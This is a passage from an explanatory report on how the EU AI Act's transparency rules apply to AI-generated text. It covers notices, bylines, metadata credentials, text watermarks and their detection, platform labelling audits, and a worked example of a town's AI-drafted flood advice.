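| Line near a chat window | A warning that the chatbot can make mistakes | It stays behind |
| Sentence in the output | "AI-generated" at the start of an answer | It comes along if the selection includes it |
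| Byline | A named AI tool or an automated service above an article | It usually stays behind |
| Colophon, a note on how a work was made | An AI statement at the end of a research paper | It stays with the complete file but not with an excerpt |
| Notice added by publishing software | A line beside an AI summary on a news site | It usually stays behind |
| Platform tag | An AI label on a social media post | It stays behind |

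JournalismPakistan's *AI reshapes newsroom work while sparking disclosure debate* has a notice beside an AI feature for exploring the article. The notice warns that AI-generated responses "may occasionally be incomplete" and refers readers to the original article for the full, verified report. This is clear enough on the page, but a reader who pastes a response into an email will probably not include the warning.

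Bylines can be vague or misleading about AI use. Russell and colleagues report that Advance Publications, which owns several large local news sites, discloses AI use in its weather reports. One of the most common bylines among the republished articles in their sample was "Advance Local Weather Alerts". Readers might guess that the report was automated, but the byline doesn't mention AI. In another case, an entire newspaper was AI-generated, with invented reporters in its bylines.

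Research papers often include a note near the end about how they were produced. In theirs, He and Bu state that they used Gemini and GPT-5 to polish some of the language, checked the result and take responsibility for it. This explains the AI's role much better than a two-word label could, but only to people who read that far.

Publishing software can add notices automatically. Labrador CMS, a system for news sites, advertises notices for AI summaries and AI-assisted articles. A publisher can set one policy for the whole site, let editors decide for each article, or have a notice appear whenever AI was used on the text. Publishers outside the EU can switch the notices off. The software also logs when a journalist edits an AI draft, and the company presents this log as evidence for the human-review exemption. The log is weak evidence on its own, because a journalist can edit a draft without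 checking the facts.

Chatbot phrases sometimes end up in published work by accident. In 2024, the journal *Surfaces and Interfaces* published a paper on lithium batteries whose introduction began "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic". In November 2025, the Pakistani newspaper *Dawn* printed a business report that ended with a chatbot's offer to write a snappier version. The newspaper later said it had used AI to edit the report, against its own policy.

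Such a phrase stays with the text better than most deliberate notices because it is part of the wording. But it doesn't reliably show how the text was made. *Dawn*'s readers could easily have concluded that a chatbot had written the whole report. Counting these phrases would also be a poor way to measure how common AI writing is, since it would catch only the people who didn't read their text before publishing it.

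### Credentials on files and watermarks in text

AI companies' machine-readable marks don't depend on an editor's decision. Anthropic watermarks Claude's text and attaches signed C2PA metadata, called a Content Credential, to supported files. Its help page gives only PNG and JPEG images as examples, so it's unclear whether Word documents or PDFs get a credential too. If the official in the running case asks Claude for a finished Word file, the watermark may be the only mark in it, although the EU's Code calls for both a watermark and metadata.

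Unlike the watermark, the credential is also available through another company's cloud service only if that service includes Claude's own file-creation features. Anthropic lists these features for Amazon and Microsoft but not for Google.

Anyone can use Anthropic's free Content Checker to check a file for a credential, but only approved organisations can use the watermark detector. A resident could therefore check an AI-made flood map on a town's website if the image still had its metadata, but could not check the paragraph below it for a watermark.

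A credential shows that Claude processed a file, but not that Claude created its contents. For example, if someone uses Claude to convert a file, the converted file can have a credential even if a person made everything in it.

Kovalchuk (2026) objects in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* that Anthropic's marks cover only the moment of generation and can disappear afterwards. This applies more to the credentials than to the watermark, which stays in the text when it is copied.

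### What platforms do with labels and metadata

*Drowning in AI Slop*, an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, provides the best recent evidence on whether metadata survives publication. It tested images and video but not text, which it left to future research.

On 21 September 2026, the researchers used ten AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. They confirmed that 15 of the files had standard machine-readable marks, uploaded the files to each platform that accepted the format, and checked 24 hours later whether the platform had added an AI label.

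| Platform | Uploads | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 17 | 14 (82%) |
| TikTok | 17 | 10 (59%) |
| X | 17 | 7 (41%) |
| YouTube | 8 | 5 (63%) |
| Total | 59 | 36 (61%) |

Platforms did not always label content that carried metadata. OpenAI's image and video each had metadata, a C2PA record and invisible watermarks, but TikTok labelled neither and YouTube did not label the video. The percentages are rough because they come from a few uploads by a single account.

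The researchers then downloaded the posts where they could and checked the files again. Most of the original marks had disappeared, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own verification tools could still detect. Only TikTok consistently added a machine-readable record of its own label to the file, so a labelled video from another platform would usually lose that platform's label when someone downloaded and reposted it.

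Some labels were also hard to find. In a larger sample of 10,722 public posts, all the AI labels on TikTok and X were directly visible, compared with 82% on YouTube and 60% on Instagram. The rest appeared only in the post's description, one or two clicks away. The EU's Code would not accept that placement for a deployer's notice.

Pasted text would probably do worse than these images and videos. Most of the detection methods that the platforms describe rely on metadata or on signals from their own AI tools, and a paragraph written elsewhere has neither. Medium, a site for essays and articles, does look for AI writing, using detection tools and human review of every positive result, according to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform policies. Human review is a sensible precaution because the study found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let users appeal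 if their work is wrongly labelled as AI-generated.

### Early evidence on compliance

The researchers in the platform audit avoided the main weakness of the newspaper study because they had made the files themselves and knew each one was AI-generated. The same approach would work for auditing chatbot companies. In China, for example, where the rules require visible labels and metadata, a researcher could ask 20 chatbots for a short text, look for "AI生成" on the screen, export the answer as a file and inspect its metadata.

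No large-scale published study seems to have checked whether AI-generated text is labelled in practice. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026) put 2,303 questions to 20 language models, but it measured whether their answers and refusals fitted China's rules on content, not whether the answers had labels. Penalties may also be hard to track because they can come from other laws, as *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026) explains.

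Researchers can't test publishers in the same way, because they don't know which articles a newsroom wrote with AI. The project most relevant to the EU's duty on public-interest text is the Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI transparency in European news media* (2026). It began with a small group of news organisations in Hungary, Romania and Germany, and may expand to ten countries. The first report was due in November 2026, and the wider study was to follow in 2027.

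For the project, two researchers separately examine each outlet's website for AI policies, statements about human review and notices on a sample of articles, and keep an archived copy of the evidence. They plan to follow this by asking newsrooms when they use AI, who can reject a draft and when they add a notice. The project doesn't use AI detectors because the centre considers them too unreliable to support findings about particular publishers.

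This limits what the researchers can conclude from an article without a notice. A person may have written it, the rule may not cover it, or an editor may have reviewed it properly. They will therefore report only that they saw no notice, unless the outlet has said the text was AI-generated. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *Who has to say it was AI?* adds that a visible notice is not an admission of poor editing either, because some outlets choose to label more than they have to.

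The centre also says that the law doesn't appear to require outlets to name their responsible editor publicly, so it won't treat a missing name as a violation. Under the European Commission's Guidelines, however, the name and contact details should be easy to find. A regulator could therefore consider a website incomplete even if the researchers find it acceptable.

Experiments can't show how often readers see a notice, which may matter more than its wording. In the persuasion experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, a label roughly tripled the share of readers who knew that AI had written a message. If only 3.5% of AI-written articles have a notice, very few newspaper readers get that benefit. Interviews could help explain why notices are so rare, but newsrooms take part voluntarily, and those that publish AI text without reading it are probably the least likely to volunteer.

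## Whether a notice or metadata counts as compliance

To keep costs down, an AI company could try to comply with Article 50(2) by just printing "AI-generated" above every answer, or by just attaching metadata to its files. The article's wording does not expressly forbid either approach. The case against each rests on the four quality requirements and on how the European Commission and the Code's drafters interpret them.

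### A fixed phrase as the provider's mark

If every chatbot began its answers with "AI-generated text:", a program could find the phrase with an ordinary search, in a text of any length and without a secret key. The phrase would cost almost nothing to add, and readers would understand it too. The same search would work for every company's output, which would make the phrase more interoperable than any current watermark. It would also survive printing and scanning, which the Code lists among the changes that marks should withstand.

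The European Commission accepts visible labels only in addition to a provider's mark. It accepts them mainly because they help deployers meet their own labelling duties. This is official guidance, so a provider could still argue in court that a fixed phrase is machine-readable in the ordinary sense, but it would probably lose because the mark must also be robust.

Anyone can delete the phrase in a second, and most people who did so would not be hiding anything. The official in the running case, for example, would cut a chatbot's opening line before sending the text to a colleague. Copying an excerpt can also remove the phrase. If it appears only above the first of the flood advice's five paragraphs, someone who copies a later paragraph leaves it behind. The provider could repeat it above every paragraph, but a single find-and-replace would remove all five copies, and readers would soon tire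 of them.

The official isn't an attacker, but ordinary tidying still removes a phrase, while a watermark usually disappears only after fairly substantial editing. A defender of the phrase can reply that people can remove watermarks too, but the proof that Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) cite in *Watermarking* is about attackers. It shows that no text watermark can withstand every attacker who has suitable tools and wants to keep the text's quality.

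A fixed phrase can also break structured output. A program that expects {"level_m": 2.1} will normally reject a response that starts with "AI-generated text:". This objection is weaker now that the Commission excludes source code and messages that only machines process. It still applies to structured text that people eventually read, such as subtitles or a table of river levels. A developer could move the label into a separate field, but the label would then be metadata.

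The Commission lets a notice replace a mark in one narrow case. The AI system must generate the content in real time, and people must consume it immediately without anyone storing or sharing it. Such content may go unmarked if marking isn't technically feasible and people know that AI produced it. A notice at the start of a session is enough to inform them. This exception could cover what a character says in a video game, but it is unlikely to cover a chatbot's answer, because the user can save and copy it.

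### Metadata as the provider's mark

Signed metadata is much more precise than a phrase. It can identify the company that issued it, and a valid signature is very hard to forge. Bontcheva and colleagues describe it as the only type of mark that already has interoperability standards. For a document that stays a PDF, such as a report in a public archive, signed metadata is better evidence than a watermark.

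Metadata stays with the file, so it is lost when someone copies the words. Delivering every answer as a PDF wouldn't prevent this, because people can copy words out of a PDF too. The Commission accepts metadata alone only where technical barriers stop the output from leaving the product. Bontcheva and colleagues exempt those products from their robustness requirement, which suggests fairly clearly that they don't expect metadata to meet it elsewhere.

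Metadata in invisible characters would, at least sometimes, be copied along with the text. But the Code doesn't recognise this method for free-form text, and the Unicode Consortium may soon make it clearly non-conformant. A provider that relied on it alone would take a considerable risk.

### A weak watermark or a notice that people can delete

A watermark that detectors sometimes miss is not obviously better than a phrase that can always be found unless someone deletes it. In the independent test of SynthID-Text, the detector found a little under 60% of 400-token passages. If more than 60% of users left the phrase in place, searching for it would find a larger share of AI text than that detector did.

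Nobody seems to have measured how many people would leave a default notice in place. In the newspaper study, only 3.5% of the flagged articles had a notice, but editors had to add it themselves. The share could be much higher if the notice were there by default, because people often leave default settings alone.

A text could also carry both marks. Suppose half of users keep the phrase, and a detector finds the watermark in 57% of texts. If the two were independent, at least one mark would remain detectable in about 79% of texts (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.57). The real figure would probably be lower, because someone who rewrites a text heavily is also likely to delete the phrase.

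For a 40-word alert, the phrase is clearly better, since the text has too few words for a watermark. For a long text that somebody wants to pass off as their own, the watermark is better because it doesn't depend on that person cooperating. This is a decent reason for the EU to require a watermark from the provider and a notice from the publisher.

A resident who posts an AI-written complaint about a flood wall in a personal capacity doesn't have to include a notice, and other residents can't use current watermark detectors. If the provider added a phrase to the text, at least some of them would know that AI wrote it.

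### What "technically feasible" excuses

In Article 50(2), the condition "as far as this is technically feasible" applies grammatically to the quality of the provider's solution. It limits how well a mark has to work, but doesn't obviously excuse a provider from adding one.

The feasibility condition does sometimes allow content to go unmarked. The Commission's exception for real-time content depends on marking being infeasible, and the Code's exemption for text under 200 tokens rests on similar reasoning. The dispute is therefore about how broadly the condition applies.

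Constable and Hadley predicted in January 2026 that Microsoft, at least, would argue in the AI Office's meetings on the Code for plain text to be "out of scope for enforcement of Article 50". As Microsoft's representative, Constable was well placed to know, but this is a prediction in a background paper, not a published legal position. They didn't give the company's reasons.

The best argument for that position would be that no available technique meets all four requirements, so the law can't sensibly expect a mark. Plain text cannot hold ordinary metadata, and watermarks in it are unreliable when the text is short or edited. The Unicode engineers Constable and Hadley read the law as implying structured formats such as PDF and HTML, which would support this argument, though they warned that regulators might not share their reading.

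The article's phrase "machine-readable format" gives a little support to the reading that it covers only text in files. But the article lists text alongside audio, images and video without that limit, and the Commission's definition of text doesn't mention files either. The Commission also applies the idea of structure to the mark rather than to the text. Google had already been watermarking Gemini's text for two years when the rules took effect, so it is hard to argue that no method was feasible.

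The Code's drafters accepted half of the argument, dropping metadata for free-form text but keeping the watermark. Microsoft has since signed the section for providers, so it has committed to watermarking longer free-form text, whatever it argued in the meetings. A court could still adopt the engineers' reading, but that seems unlikely.

Providers do not always have to use the best available mark, because the Commission asks only for accepted good practice and lets them consider cost. It is less clear how much detection a provider may give up for speed, for example by using speculative decoding. The Commission judges feasibility within "the specific technical architecture and operational environment concerned", which might help a provider with a fast system, but it rejects excuses based on one provider's resources. A provider that lost nearly half its detections, as happened with SynthID-Text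 in the tests by Meta's researchers, would probably have to show that the alternatives were disproportionately expensive.

Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency as Architecture*, complained before the final Code appeared that it was unclear who decides what is feasible, by what standard and when. These questions now have a partial answer. Providers make the first assessment and must keep it up to date, market surveillance authorities can challenge it, and the Court of Justice makes the final decision. But neither the Commission nor the Code's drafters have set a minimum detection rate, so a provider whose detector finds 60% of its marked texts can't look up whether that is enough.

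### The evidence a provider should have

The Code requires signatories to test their marks before launch and regularly afterwards. They must measure error rates on texts of different lengths and subjects, including texts from other sources, and check whether the mark survives changes such as swapping in synonyms, paraphrasing and translation. The Code sets no numerical test of effectiveness. Instead, signatories assess whether people can use the detector and understand its results, and they may ask a panel of users.

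Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies may use their own, which lets them decide much of how they are tested, though authorities can review the results. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, expects much to depend on how the authorities assess compliance in practice.

Schmitt and colleagues doubt that any label added to a finished text can be adequate. In their example, an automated fact-checking system combines several sources, then a journalist edits the result and perhaps sends it through the system again. No common format can show which words came from whom. They want developers to build source tracking into such systems from the start. This would be useful, but the Commission doesn't currently require providers to record a text's full history. Schmitt and colleagues also read Article 50(2) as requiring a label that people can understand as well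 as a machine-readable mark. The later Guidelines don't support that reading, because a detector with a readable result is enough.

Delbianco and colleagues accept that watermarks will often fail and ask providers to document when. Their detector compares a text's score with the scores of known marked and unmarked texts of a similar kind. For the unmarked group, it calculates:

p = (1 + number of unmarked texts that score at least as high) / (number of unmarked texts + 1)

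Suppose the provider has 499 unmarked texts, and two of them score at least as high as the flood advice. Then p is 3/500, or 0.006. If the provider accepts a 1% false alarm rate, that is low enough to rule out "unmarked". The detector then makes the same comparison with 499 marked texts, counting those that score no higher than the advice. If 150 do, p is 151/500, or about 0.30, so "marked" remains plausible. The detector reports that the evidence supports a watermark.

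If 20 unmarked texts had scored at least as high, p would be 21/500, or 0.042. The detector could then rule out neither explanation at the chosen limits and would report an inconclusive result. A company needs at least 99 unmarked texts of the relevant kind to use a 1% limit.

Delbianco and colleagues tested the idea on simulated text with a simplified, one-round version of the tournament watermark. Each token's score depended on that token and the four before it. If an editor replaces one token in ten, the chance that all five remain is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the average signal shrinks to 59%. The text length required for detection grows with the inverse square of the signal, so an edited text must be about 2.9 times as long to provide the same evidence. For example, an edited 200-token text provides about as much evidence as an unedited 70-token text.

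With these edits, the detector confirmed the watermark in only 24% of marked 200-token texts, and about two thirds were inconclusive. At 3,200 tokens, it confirmed the watermark in about 90%. Delbianco and colleagues conclude that "a duty to mark is not a warranty of detectability", which seems right. A provider can comply with the Code and still be unable to give a firm answer about most lightly edited 200-token texts.

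The detector's results depend as much on the comparison texts as on the watermark. When the researchers replaced 15% of the tokens but compared the edited texts with unedited watermarked ones, the detector wrongly reported no support for a watermark in 80% to 99.8% of cases, instead of about 10%. A company that tests only unedited chatbot answers could make this mistake with almost all the text it finds online.

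The simulation used artificial word choices and only replaced tokens, whereas real editors also cut, add and rearrange text. Its exact percentages therefore don't predict how Claude's or ChatGPT's detector will perform. They are more useful as evidence of what kind of testing regulators should ask for.

Delbianco and colleagues propose a public certificate for each watermark and a signed report for each check. The table shows how their evidence relates to the law's four requirements.

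| Requirement | Evidence the provider would publish | What it would not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Share of texts covered, detection rates and inconclusive results | That every text has a mark |
| Reliable | Error rates by language, length and subject | That a particular result is correct |
| Robust | Results after specified edits and attacks | That nobody can remove the mark |
| Interoperable | A standard way to find and query the detector | That different companies' scores mean the same thing |

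The certificate would also have to state how much freedom the model had in choosing words. In the simulation, the detector was inconclusive for 5% of one group of texts and 52% of another group with more predictable wording, even though both groups had the same length and the same amount of editing.

The Code also gives companies a reason not to improve their text detectors. It lets them restrict access while the results are unreliable, so a company that improves its detector may have to open it to the public. Delbianco and colleagues point out that the company partly controls how quickly this happens. Published error rates would make it easier to tell whether a restriction was still justified.

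### The EU rules applied to six outputs

The table applies the rules to six common outputs, with the public-interest article in two versions. "Provider" refers to the duty to mark, and "deployer" to the duty to inform readers. The answers for providers assume that they follow the Code.

| Output | Who must act | Is metadata enough? | Is a notice enough? | How certain is this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
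| Chat answer of more than 200 tokens | Provider | No | No | Fairly certain, based on the Code |
| Word or PDF report | Provider; also the deployer if it publishes unreviewed public-interest text | No, the provider also needs a watermark | For the deployer only | Fairly certain, based on the Code |
| Programming-interface response | Usually the firm whose product shows the text to people | Probably not | No | Uncertain |
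| Source code | Nobody | Not needed | Not needed | Fairly certain, based on the Guidelines |
| 40-word public alert | Deployer, unless someone has properly reviewed it; provider if its system produces a file | For the provider of a file only | For the deployer only | Certain for the deployer, less so for the provider |
| Public-interest article without human review | Provider and deployer | No | For the deployer only | Very certain about the notice, which is in the Act |
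| Public-interest article with human review and editorial responsibility | Provider | No | Not needed | Certain about the exemption, less so about whether a given review qualifies |

Chat windows often have a notice anyway, because Article 50(1) separately requires providers to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A line such as "You are talking to an AI assistant" can satisfy that duty, but it doesn't mark the answers as AI-generated, so the provider still needs the watermark.

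The Code's two layers apply to a Word or PDF report when the AI system generates, changes or exports the file. The position is less clear when an assistant built into a word processor writes one paragraph of a document that a person began. The file supports metadata, so the Code seems to require it, but a label on the whole document could suggest that AI wrote all of it. A record of which part the assistant changed would be more accurate. The Code encourages providers to record the kind of change made to existing content, but doesn't require them to.

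The rules are hardest to apply when a firm uses another company's model through a programming interface. Suppose a small firm sends the town's questions to a large AI company's model and displays the answers in its own "Flood Assistant". Barnes & Thornburg advise that such a firm is very likely the provider of that system. The firm can rely on the AI company's watermark but remains responsible for ensuring that the answers are marked. This matters with OpenAI's models because their watermark is off by default for such firms.

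A JSON response arguably meets the Code's definition of containerised text, which would require two layers of marking. But the Code's examples are documents and web pages, and the town never sees the JSON or any label stored in it. The firm should therefore at least have the watermark.

Article 50 doesn't mention code, so the exclusion for source code depends entirely on the Commission's interpretation. That interpretation is sensible, and a court would probably follow it. It is less clear that the exclusion covers a long instruction manual accompanying the code, because people read a manual much as they read any other text.

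The alert is about 53 tokens long, well below the Code's threshold for a watermark. If the AI system produces it as a PDF, the provider still needs signed metadata, because the Code exempts very short text only from the watermark. This seems to be the only ordinary case among the six in which metadata alone is enough for a provider. In a chat window, the same alert may have no mark.

A town must put a notice on an AI-generated flood alert if nobody has reviewed it. The Commission gives AI-generated safety warnings as an example of text that needs no notice when a public official approves them and the responsible agency takes responsibility for their content. The official has to check the facts, though, and an alert that a flood sensor triggers automatically at night probably gets no such check. Without that check, the alert would need "AI-generated" at the start.

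Whether a public-interest article needs a notice depends on the review, and the law firm Paul, Weiss warns publishers that merely asserting that the review took place is not enough. If an article needs a notice and other websites republish it, the Commission expects the original publisher to take proportionate steps to keep the notice visible, for example through its contracts with those websites.

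### The outcome for the flood text

The official's 300 words are about 400 tokens, so the company behind the chatbot had to watermark them. It didn't have to attach metadata, because the official copied the answer from the chat window instead of asking for a file.

Nobody has to add anything to the email or the Word draft, because the watermark is still in the wording of both unless the official has changed too many words.

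The town must put a clear notice at the start of the advice on its website if nobody with relevant knowledge has checked it. Neither the chatbot company's watermark nor metadata in the web page would meet this duty. The page needs no notice if the town's flood engineer checks the facts and approves the final version, and the town takes editorial responsibility.

In that second outcome, the company and the town have both complied, but a resident sees no label and can't use the watermark detector. A newspaper with access to the detector might find the watermark if the official had edited the text only lightly. A positive result wouldn't show that the town had broken the law, because it doesn't indicate whether the engineer reviewed the text.

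If the official instead wrote the advice and the chatbot only corrected the grammar, the company has no duty to mark the text, although it may still contain a watermark. The town probably needs no notice either, but the exception for standard editing appears only in the paragraph of Article 50 on providers. The paragraph on deployers covers text that AI has "manipulated" and has no such exception. A court would be unlikely to treat a few grammar corrections as manipulation. The town can remove most of the doubt by having the flood engineer check the corrected version before it goes online.
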